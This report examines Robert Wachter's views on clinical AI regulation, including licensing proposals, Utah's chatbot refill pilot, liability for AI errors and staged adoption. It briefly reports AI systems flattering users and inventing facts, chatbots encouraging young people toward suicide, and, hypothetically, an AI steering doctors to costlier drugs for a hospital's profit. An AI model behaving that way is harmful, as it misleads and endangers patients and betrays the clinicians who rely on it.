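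David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, and Bakul Patel had already argued in NEJM AI in 2024 for regulating clinical AI more as medicine regulates clinicians. Bressman and colleagues worked out the parallel in detail in their 2025 paper, which is more explicit than Bergman's account about withdrawing an AI from use. According to Penn LDI's summary, a digital licensing board could put an AI on probation, require patches, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. A hospital could also remove the AI's local privileges, as it can a surgeon's. Bressman and colleagues left more of the work to existing bodies, with the FDA possibly keeping its role before launch and state medical boards handling discipline.

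The exams are the weakest of Bergman's steps. Bressman, who supports licensing, wrote in the same month that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably with real patients. Most of the assessment therefore has to happen in the supervised stage, which again relies on human reviewers, though only for a limited period.

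Annual renewal may also be too infrequent. Wachter objects to one-off approval because software changes, and developers may replace a model several times in a year. An annual licence would meet his objection only if a substantial update triggered a new test, and the office would have to decide which updates were substantial.

An editorial published alongside Bressman's paper raised objections that apply to both proposals. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called licensing a "clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility. But they asked who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions, and they doubted whether a body like a medical board could acquire the expertise it needed. They also expected that some central regulation would still be needed to examine each model's potential for harm before launch. A single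 federal office would partly address the concern about expertise, since 50 state boards would not each have to hire people who understand language models. But it would not settle who is responsible for a licensed AI's decisions, including who pays for its errors.

### Utah's prescription refills

Utah has gone ahead without any such office. In October 2025 it began a pilot in which Doctronic, a company that markets itself as an AI doctor, renews prescriptions through a chatbot. According to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the state announced the pilot only on 6 January and justified it on the grounds that renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity and that patients who run out of their drugs get sicker.

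The chatbot evaluates the patient and recommends renewals for nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, according to an opinion piece in STAT News (2026). Politico reported at the launch that the list left out painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables, and that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the chatbot acted alone in that class. A patient who reports a reaction to the medicine goes to a doctor.

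Wachter approves of using a chatbot to renew prescriptions. "I think that's great," he told KFF, adding that it needs testing and that patients and doctors generally don't want an appointment for a refill. He spoke as though the chatbot were already working without physician review. Less than three weeks earlier, Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) had reported that a human was still approving every renewal.

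Utah's Medical Licensing Board disagreed with him. In April it called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and complained that it had learned of it only after the launch. It argued that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal drugs for months or years. The state agencies declined to suspend the pilot, citing the safeguards in their agreement with the company. The board has a point, and a reviewer who checks only whether each renewal was acceptable could miss this problem. But a busy doctor approving refills may miss it too, so the fair comparison is with how doctors actually handle refills.

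The law is also unsettled. Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Bressman replies that the chatbot meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance, and that a bill pending in Congress to let AI prescribe would hardly be necessary if the law already allowed it. As of April, the FDA had not commented publicly.

Public accounts of the pilot describe its rules and the arguments over them but give no figures for errors, escalations or harm. The review threshold alone would not provide much reassurance. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, even assuming the doctors missed nothing. For a commonly prescribed drug, that rate would affect many patients.

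Utah's approach has the narrow scope and supervised stage that the JAMA proposal calls for, but it lacks the proposal's independent standard for entry. Bressman complains that companies are defining their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them and promising to study performance later.

### Two other meanings of "licence"

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, also wants to license clinical AI, but its model bill for state legislatures works very differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the version of 25 September. A company applies to the state for a provisional two-year licence. If the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company gets the licence automatically on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricts what an AI provider may do needs a two-thirds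 vote of a board appointed by the governor. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

Cicero and the JAMA paper both start from the shortage of clinicians, and Cicero's deadline addresses a reasonable fear that regulators will stall. But the JAMA proposal keeps an AI without evidence out of the clinic, whereas Cicero's bill lets it in if the state misses the deadline. That will happen often if Rittenberg and colleagues are right that regulators will struggle to find expertise.

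The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician, and the full title of its article *Who can be licensed as a physician?* includes the answer "Not AI". In June 2026 its delegates resolved to press for laws under which AI tools are "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to another report on Awesome Capital (2026). In the same resolution, they told the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous AI. By October the AMA had published a framework that uses the word "licensure". According to a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic, the term means permission for an AI to work in "a defined clinical capacity", which the AMA distinguishes from a doctor's licence.

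That is close to the limited scope in Bergman's third step. Nobody in the JAMA group proposes to give software the broad authority that a medical licence gives a doctor. The disagreement is over whether a physician must direct the AI's work in each case, and the June resolution and the JAMA paper are hard to reconcile on that point.

### Why chatbots for patients worry him more

Wachter told KFF that he worries more about AI that patients use directly than about tools a hospital brings in. A hospital like his has reasons to be careful because it wants to avoid lawsuits, protect its reputation and meet its duty to its patients. Its doctors and nurses will also sometimes notice when a tool goes wrong. A patient alone with a chatbot can't really tell correct information from "crazy information" and often doesn't know which details to provide. Some patients trust the answer completely and don't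 see a doctor when they should.

He also fears hidden conflicts of interest. A drug company could pay to influence a chatbot's recommendations, and the patient would have no way of knowing. Companies that offer general chatbots aren't covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, so patients who upload their records have to trust those companies with the data.

Wachter does not want to keep patients away from chatbots. He thinks they are probably better than Google or a cousin who is a veterinarian, and he would ask two of them the same question and compare the answers. Tens of millions of people seem to benefit from talking to a chatbot about their mental health, for perhaps $20 a month, while a therapist in San Francisco charges $300 an hour. But chatbots have occasionally encouraged young people to kill themselves, and he wants regulation to address this and expects that lawsuits will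 be needed too.

Wachter is clearer about how a medical chatbot should work than about how the law should regulate it. He thinks it should know the patient's history and behave more like a doctor, asking where the headache is and whether the neck hurts before it offers an answer. He says only that patients need a regulatory framework better than hoping the tool works. His concerns imply rules that would require testing with laypeople instead of written cases, disclosure of payments, and referral of urgent cases to a human.

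The JAMA licence might cover some of these products, because a chatbot that decides a patient's treatment with no clinician involved fits the paper's definition. But a company could avoid the licence by calling its chatbot a source of general information, much as Bressman says companies now avoid the FDA. Unless the law takes into account how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it, licensing would apply mainly to companies that say they practise medicine.

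### Does he have an answer or not?

Less than three weeks after JAMA published the licensing proposal, KFF released the interview in which Wachter said of regulation, "I have no idea." He was describing the chapter on regulation in *A Giant Leap*, and joked that he had reached the "really brilliant conclusion" that the problem is hard. He then said society would do best to start from scratch and work out how much to regulate the doctor, the health system and the company that sells directly to patients.

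The paper proposes a procedure for AI that acts without a clinician, while the remark concerns the whole field, most of which the paper does not cover. In the same interview, Wachter called it "directionally correct" to assess AI roughly as medicine assesses physicians, which is the paper's central idea.

They differ in their confidence in licensing. The paper calls it a safer path, and Bergman wants Congress to legislate it. Wachter, who once chaired the American Board of Internal Medicine, told KFF that medicine is "not all that great" at judging whether its doctors are any good. If he is right, licensing AI the way medicine licenses doctors would repeat some of the same failures, and the office would need better evidence about its AI systems than medical boards have about their physicians.

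## Liability and the pace of adoption

A licence would settle what an AI may do, but not who is liable when it harms a patient. Wachter takes this problem from Michelle Mello's example of the physician lulled into trusting an AI that had been right 20 times in a row. He told Health Populi that Mello asked whether it is fair that this physician is "the one who's going to get sued" when the AI then fails. The law would hold the physician to a standard that few colleagues could meet.

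### Whom can a patient sue?

For now, liability for clinical AI falls mostly on the doctor and the hospital. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports the view of Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, that providers remain liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use.

One reason is a doctrine that courts developed for prescription drugs. A manufacturer that properly warns the doctor has usually met its duty to warn, because the doctor is a "learned intermediary" who decides what the patient gets. The legal analysis *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that this doctrine now concentrates liability on clinicians and shields developers from liability for failures that clinicians can hardly detect. Contracts can have the same effect. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) describes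 an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final decisions to doctors.

Doctors who disagree with an AI run a different risk. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the missed condition was lung cancer. They were easier on radiologists when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they heard how often the AI was wrong.

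These findings come from mock jurors, and there are few real precedents. But if real juries behave this way, a radiologist who misses a bleed along with the AI is less likely to be found liable than one who misses it alone. That gives doctors a legal reason to agree with the AI when hospitals want them to check it. Bernstein's own concern is that doctors will order extra scans to protect themselves.

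Hospitals are also uneasy. Anderson describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Much of this will depend on indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine which side covers the other's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA singled out vendors' use of these clauses in the liability framework it published in October.

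Patients could also sue the developer, arguing that the AI is a defective product. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes proposals to extend product liability to algorithms, which would matter most where no doctor took part. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already finding companies responsible for what their AI does, but that it is still unclear how to prove fault in an opaque model. Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance, and Anderson says the state is considering shared liability.

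In November the AMA asked for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and publish performance data, and it would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when they make doctors use a particular tool. The AMA has an obvious interest in these proposals, but its principle that accountability should go to whoever best understands a tool's risks and can reduce them is close to the systems approach. A developer can repair the model and a hospital can redesign the work, while a doctor can only try to pay more attention. Legal protection would go too far if it covered doctors who approve drafts without reading them, because a just culture would still hold those doctors to account.

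The JAMA licensing paper puts much of the burden on whoever installs the AI. Bergman told Penn LDI that under the proposal the deploying institution "carries real responsibility". A hospital that neglected its duties under the licence would presumably be easier to sue. Those duties do not determine how a court should divide damages when the hospital and the developer both met the licence's requirements.

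### Lawsuits and silence

Liability also affects safety work because fear of a malpractice suit discourages staff from reporting their mistakes, and AI makes the admission more awkward. A doctor who reports a dangerous mistake in an AI-drafted message may also reveal that she approved the message, and the software may have logged how long she spent reading it. If she keeps quiet, the vendor doesn't learn of the fault, and patients elsewhere may get the same bad advice.

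The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps out of court many of the safety reports that hospitals prepare for a registered safety organisation, but it does not protect the medical record itself. Vendors also have a reason to keep quiet, since a list of known faults would help a plaintiff. These legal risks are a reason to expect under-reporting of AI errors, but they are not evidence of its extent.

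Wachter sits on the board of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer. He told Smith, who co-hosts the geriatrics podcast GeriPal, that the board had spent a lot of time on liability for clinical AI that week. He expects hospitals and insurers to ask whether a tool gives outcomes as good as a doctor's at a much lower cost, and to accept the lawsuits if it does. Malpractice, he said, "will kind of sort itself out", because patients who have no doctor to sue will sue the AI company. Until then, he expects doctors to stay in the loop longer than the AI's performance alone would justify, because there needs to be somebody to sue.

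That may turn out to be right about AI that works alone, but it doesn't help Mello's physician, who still signs the drafts. Wachter has not said whether a court should excuse the physician, or how much checking is reasonable care for someone who approves dozens of drafts a day. He told Health Populi only that there is "a lot of complexity in this".

### Better, not perfect

Wachter is willing to adopt clinical AI before the courts have settled the questions of liability. His argument starts from the state of ordinary care, which he called "awful" on GeriPal. He says it is nearly impossible to find a primary care doctor in San Francisco. One patient in five has a medical record longer than *Moby-Dick*, and no doctor can read that much in the two minutes available. He also likes to cite a study which found that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to provide the recommended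 preventive care, assuming that no patient had "the temerity to be sick".

Wachter quotes Joe Biden, "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." An AI that makes mistakes may still be much better than what patients have now. If so, waiting for a perfect one also hurts people, although incident reports don't record the harm to patients who never got an appointment. Wachter asked Gianrico Farrugia, the chief executive of the Mayo Clinic, whether he worried about damaging the best brand in health care. Farrugia replied that going too slowly was a far greater risk than going too fast. "That's my belief," Wachter told KFF, and he is trying to build the same attitude in his department.

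The conclusion holds only where the AI is better than what the patient would otherwise get. For someone facing a three-month wait, the AI doesn't have to be very good. A cancer patient who already has a capable oncologist loses little by waiting for better evidence and could be seriously harmed by bad advice. Wachter's remark to Smith that health care "can't get much worse" is the weakest part of the case, since the Septra overdose happened in a hospital that had just spent millions of dollars on making medication safer.

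His favourite comparison is with Waymo's driverless taxis, which he rides in about once a week, sometimes napping in the back. He told KFF that the evidence of their safety was "incontrovertible", with more than 100 million miles driven and no fatality. Yet when a Waymo ran over a cat in San Francisco, it made the front page, though human drivers have probably killed thousands of cats. He thinks people naturally hold machines to a higher standard, which he doesn't consider entirely unreasonable because a machine can repeat its errors on a large scale.

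The comparison with driving overstates how well medicine can measure its errors. Crashes are hard to overlook, and miles driven provide a simple way to calculate their rate. A missed diagnosis may not come to light for years, if ever, and medicine has no agreed count of the occasions on which a doctor or an AI could have missed one.

### Scribes first, treatment later

Wachter also used Waymo as a model for introducing automation in stages. In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he recalled that cars got cruise control first, then automatic braking, and that driverless cars then covered millions of miles with a human watching. He contrasted this with Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. One of Cruise's cars ran over a woman and nearly killed her, and by his account the company was out of business within a year.

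Wachter says an AI will eventually kill somebody, and he fears that if this happens before people trust the technology, it could set the field back five years. So he approves of UCSF's decision to begin with drafting notes and summarising charts. Letters asking insurers to approve a treatment also belong in this early group. Suggested diagnoses come next, at first on a doctor's phone, to be consulted much like a textbook. Treatment advice built into the patient's record comes later. He told Tradeoffs that AI scribes are "a single", not a home run. One study found that they cut doctors' documentation time by only 5% to 10%, but he values them for building a "reservoir of trust".

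Starting with low-risk tasks is sound, because a hospital can practise choosing and monitoring tools while mistakes do little harm. It is more doubtful that early successes should build public trust in riskier uses. An AI scribe's good record is almost no evidence of whether the same hospital's AI can choose between two chemotherapy drugs. If the public trusts the second because of the first, it will be making roughly the mistake that complacent clinicians make.

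### One death in place of ten

Wachter argues that after the first death involving clinical AI, the hospital should be able to say that it was monitoring the system and that the old way of working would have killed ten patients in exactly the same situation.

Nobody can observe the same patient treated both with and without the AI, so the hospital would need a comparison group. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning similar clinics to use the AI or not, then having reviewers who don't know which clinics used it count the deaths in both groups. They would have to count every death, because a tally of "deaths caused by AI" would leave out people who died when the AI gave no warning.

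Suppose such a trial had 100,000 patients in each group, with ten deaths in the ordinary group and one in the AI group. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 85 trials. That is fairly strong evidence that the AI helps, but even 200,000 patients would not quite establish "one instead of ten". By the usual 95% calculation, the AI might be preventing anywhere from about 30% of the deaths to nearly all of them.

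The calculation also assumes that deaths occur independently, which is roughly true of mistakes by different doctors but a poor assumption for software. If a hundred hospitals run the same model and an update makes it misread kidney function, all of them may start overdosing patients in the same week. A trial that ended a month earlier would have recorded one death, with no sign of the later ones. However, one correction can also reach all hundred hospitals at once, which is not possible with a hundred doctors. Whether the shared model is safer on balance depends on how quickly someone notices the error.

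It also matters who dies. If the one death is among the ten patients who would have died anyway, nobody is worse off. But the AI might save all ten and kill an eleventh, perhaps someone with unusual symptoms whom an ordinary doctor would have treated correctly. Medicine accepts this kind of trade with many drugs. The trade is much harder to defend if the people harmed keep coming from the same group, such as patients who were scarce in the training data, so the hospital would have to break down its results by type of patient. Saving more lives overall would not necessarily help in court either, because a malpractice case depends on whether the patient who was harmed received proper care, regardless of how many others were saved.

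### Is the evidence keeping up?

Two safety researchers at the University of Maryland think it isn't. Goodman and Morgan (2026) wrote *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* in January, days after the FDA loosened its guidance and Utah announced its refill pilot. They weren't responding to Wachter, and they share some of his enthusiasm because patients badly need access to care. But they argue that research has to keep pace with deployment, and they point to two gaps.

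The first gap concerns AI agents that work independently and refer difficult cases to a doctor. Goodman and Morgan compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who doesn't know there is a problem until a student turns up at the office. The arrangement relies on the AI to recognise its own limits, which they say it does much less well than passing exams. The second gap is the handover from AI to clinician. A serious problem could be missed if the clinician gets too little information or too much, and too much could also lead to needless tests. Researchers don't yet know how much to present or in what form. Goodman and Morgan want trials that follow real decisions and patients' outcomes, and they warn that independent researchers will depend on companies to share data voluntarily.

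Wachter has part of an answer. He would introduce the riskiest uses last, he wants hospitals to use other AI to help monitor the tools, and when he praised the Utah pilot he added that it needs testing. He has also said that whether patients need a human doctor for a given task is an empirical question. But trials of that size are hard to reconcile with Farrugia's view of the risks, and Wachter has not said how much evidence a hospital should have before it moves from scribes to treatment advice, or how outsiders would get the companies' data.

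### What keeps him awake

Wachter told KFF that deepfakes and security keep him up at night. Farrugia had shown him a convincing fake of a Mayo physician talking kindly to a patient, before the real physician walked in behind and waved awkwardly. Such technology could bring a specialist's expertise to rural areas, but it could also show Wachter telling people that vaccines will kill them. On security, he fears that someone will hack a pacemaker or an insulin pump and change its instructions.

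Wachter worries less about hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts, because it has become much rarer. He calls the problem of unexplained output largely "a nothing burger". He can't explain how Tylenol or anaesthesia works either, but he knows that they do. He makes an exception for researchers, who need to understand why a cancer grows. The comparison with drugs is reasonable but limited, because an AI tool, unlike Tylenol, can change when its maker updates it. Explanations also matter after an accident, when a root-cause team has to find out why the AI went wrong.

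Wachter told Tradeoffs about an Atlanta study in which a white patient received more pain medicine than a Black patient with the same fracture. An AI trained on such records could spread the pattern. He still expects AI to be better than people at finding and reducing bias, and thinks the software will be easier to fix than the humans. That is plausible, provided that someone checks for bias.

### From undecided to optimistic

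When Wachter appeared on GeriPal in April 2024, Smith thought he was undecided about whether AI held more promise or peril for health care. Wachter remembers leaning slightly towards optimism. By the time he returned to discuss *A Giant Leap*, in an episode recorded at the end of 2025, he was "quite optimistic" and thought medicine was adopting AI at "about the right pace". The tools had improved, but he gave more weight to how they were being developed and adopted. Hospitals vetted software more carefully than they had ten years earlier, and vendors had learned to have doctors and nurses work alongside their engineers. Medicine's usual caution was also tempering the pressure to adopt AI faster, which came from money and desperate need.

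Wachter's optimism has limits. In September 2026 he found Emanuel's case for autonomous AI too enthusiastic about technology. The next month, he opened a keynote to the American Academy of Ophthalmology by calling AI in medicine the greatest experiment in the profession's history. Bonavitacola (2026), in *Keynote Address Tackles AI's Role in Health Care, Eye Care*, reports that he no longer considered accuracy, bias or unexplained output major issues, and that he thought misinformation might be the biggest threat. But he also expected AI to be right 70% to 99% of the time for the foreseeable future, with humans catching the errors, and he repeated that humans are terrible at that kind of vigilance. At 70%, accuracy still seems to be a major issue. He ended by calling the status quo "in many ways" immoral and urging his audience to embrace the opportunity.

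Five days later, in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, Wachter (2026) discussed the fear that AI systems will act against human values. He granted that an AI tampering with pacemakers or surgical robots would be frightening. But he thinks health care has a bigger problem, older than AI, which is that patients, clinicians, hospitals, insurers and manufacturers often want different things. As an example, he had told Tradeoffs in March that an AI might show a doctor that a $2,000 cancer drug works as well as a $20,000 one, or it might steer her towards the expensive drug because her hospital makes more money on it.
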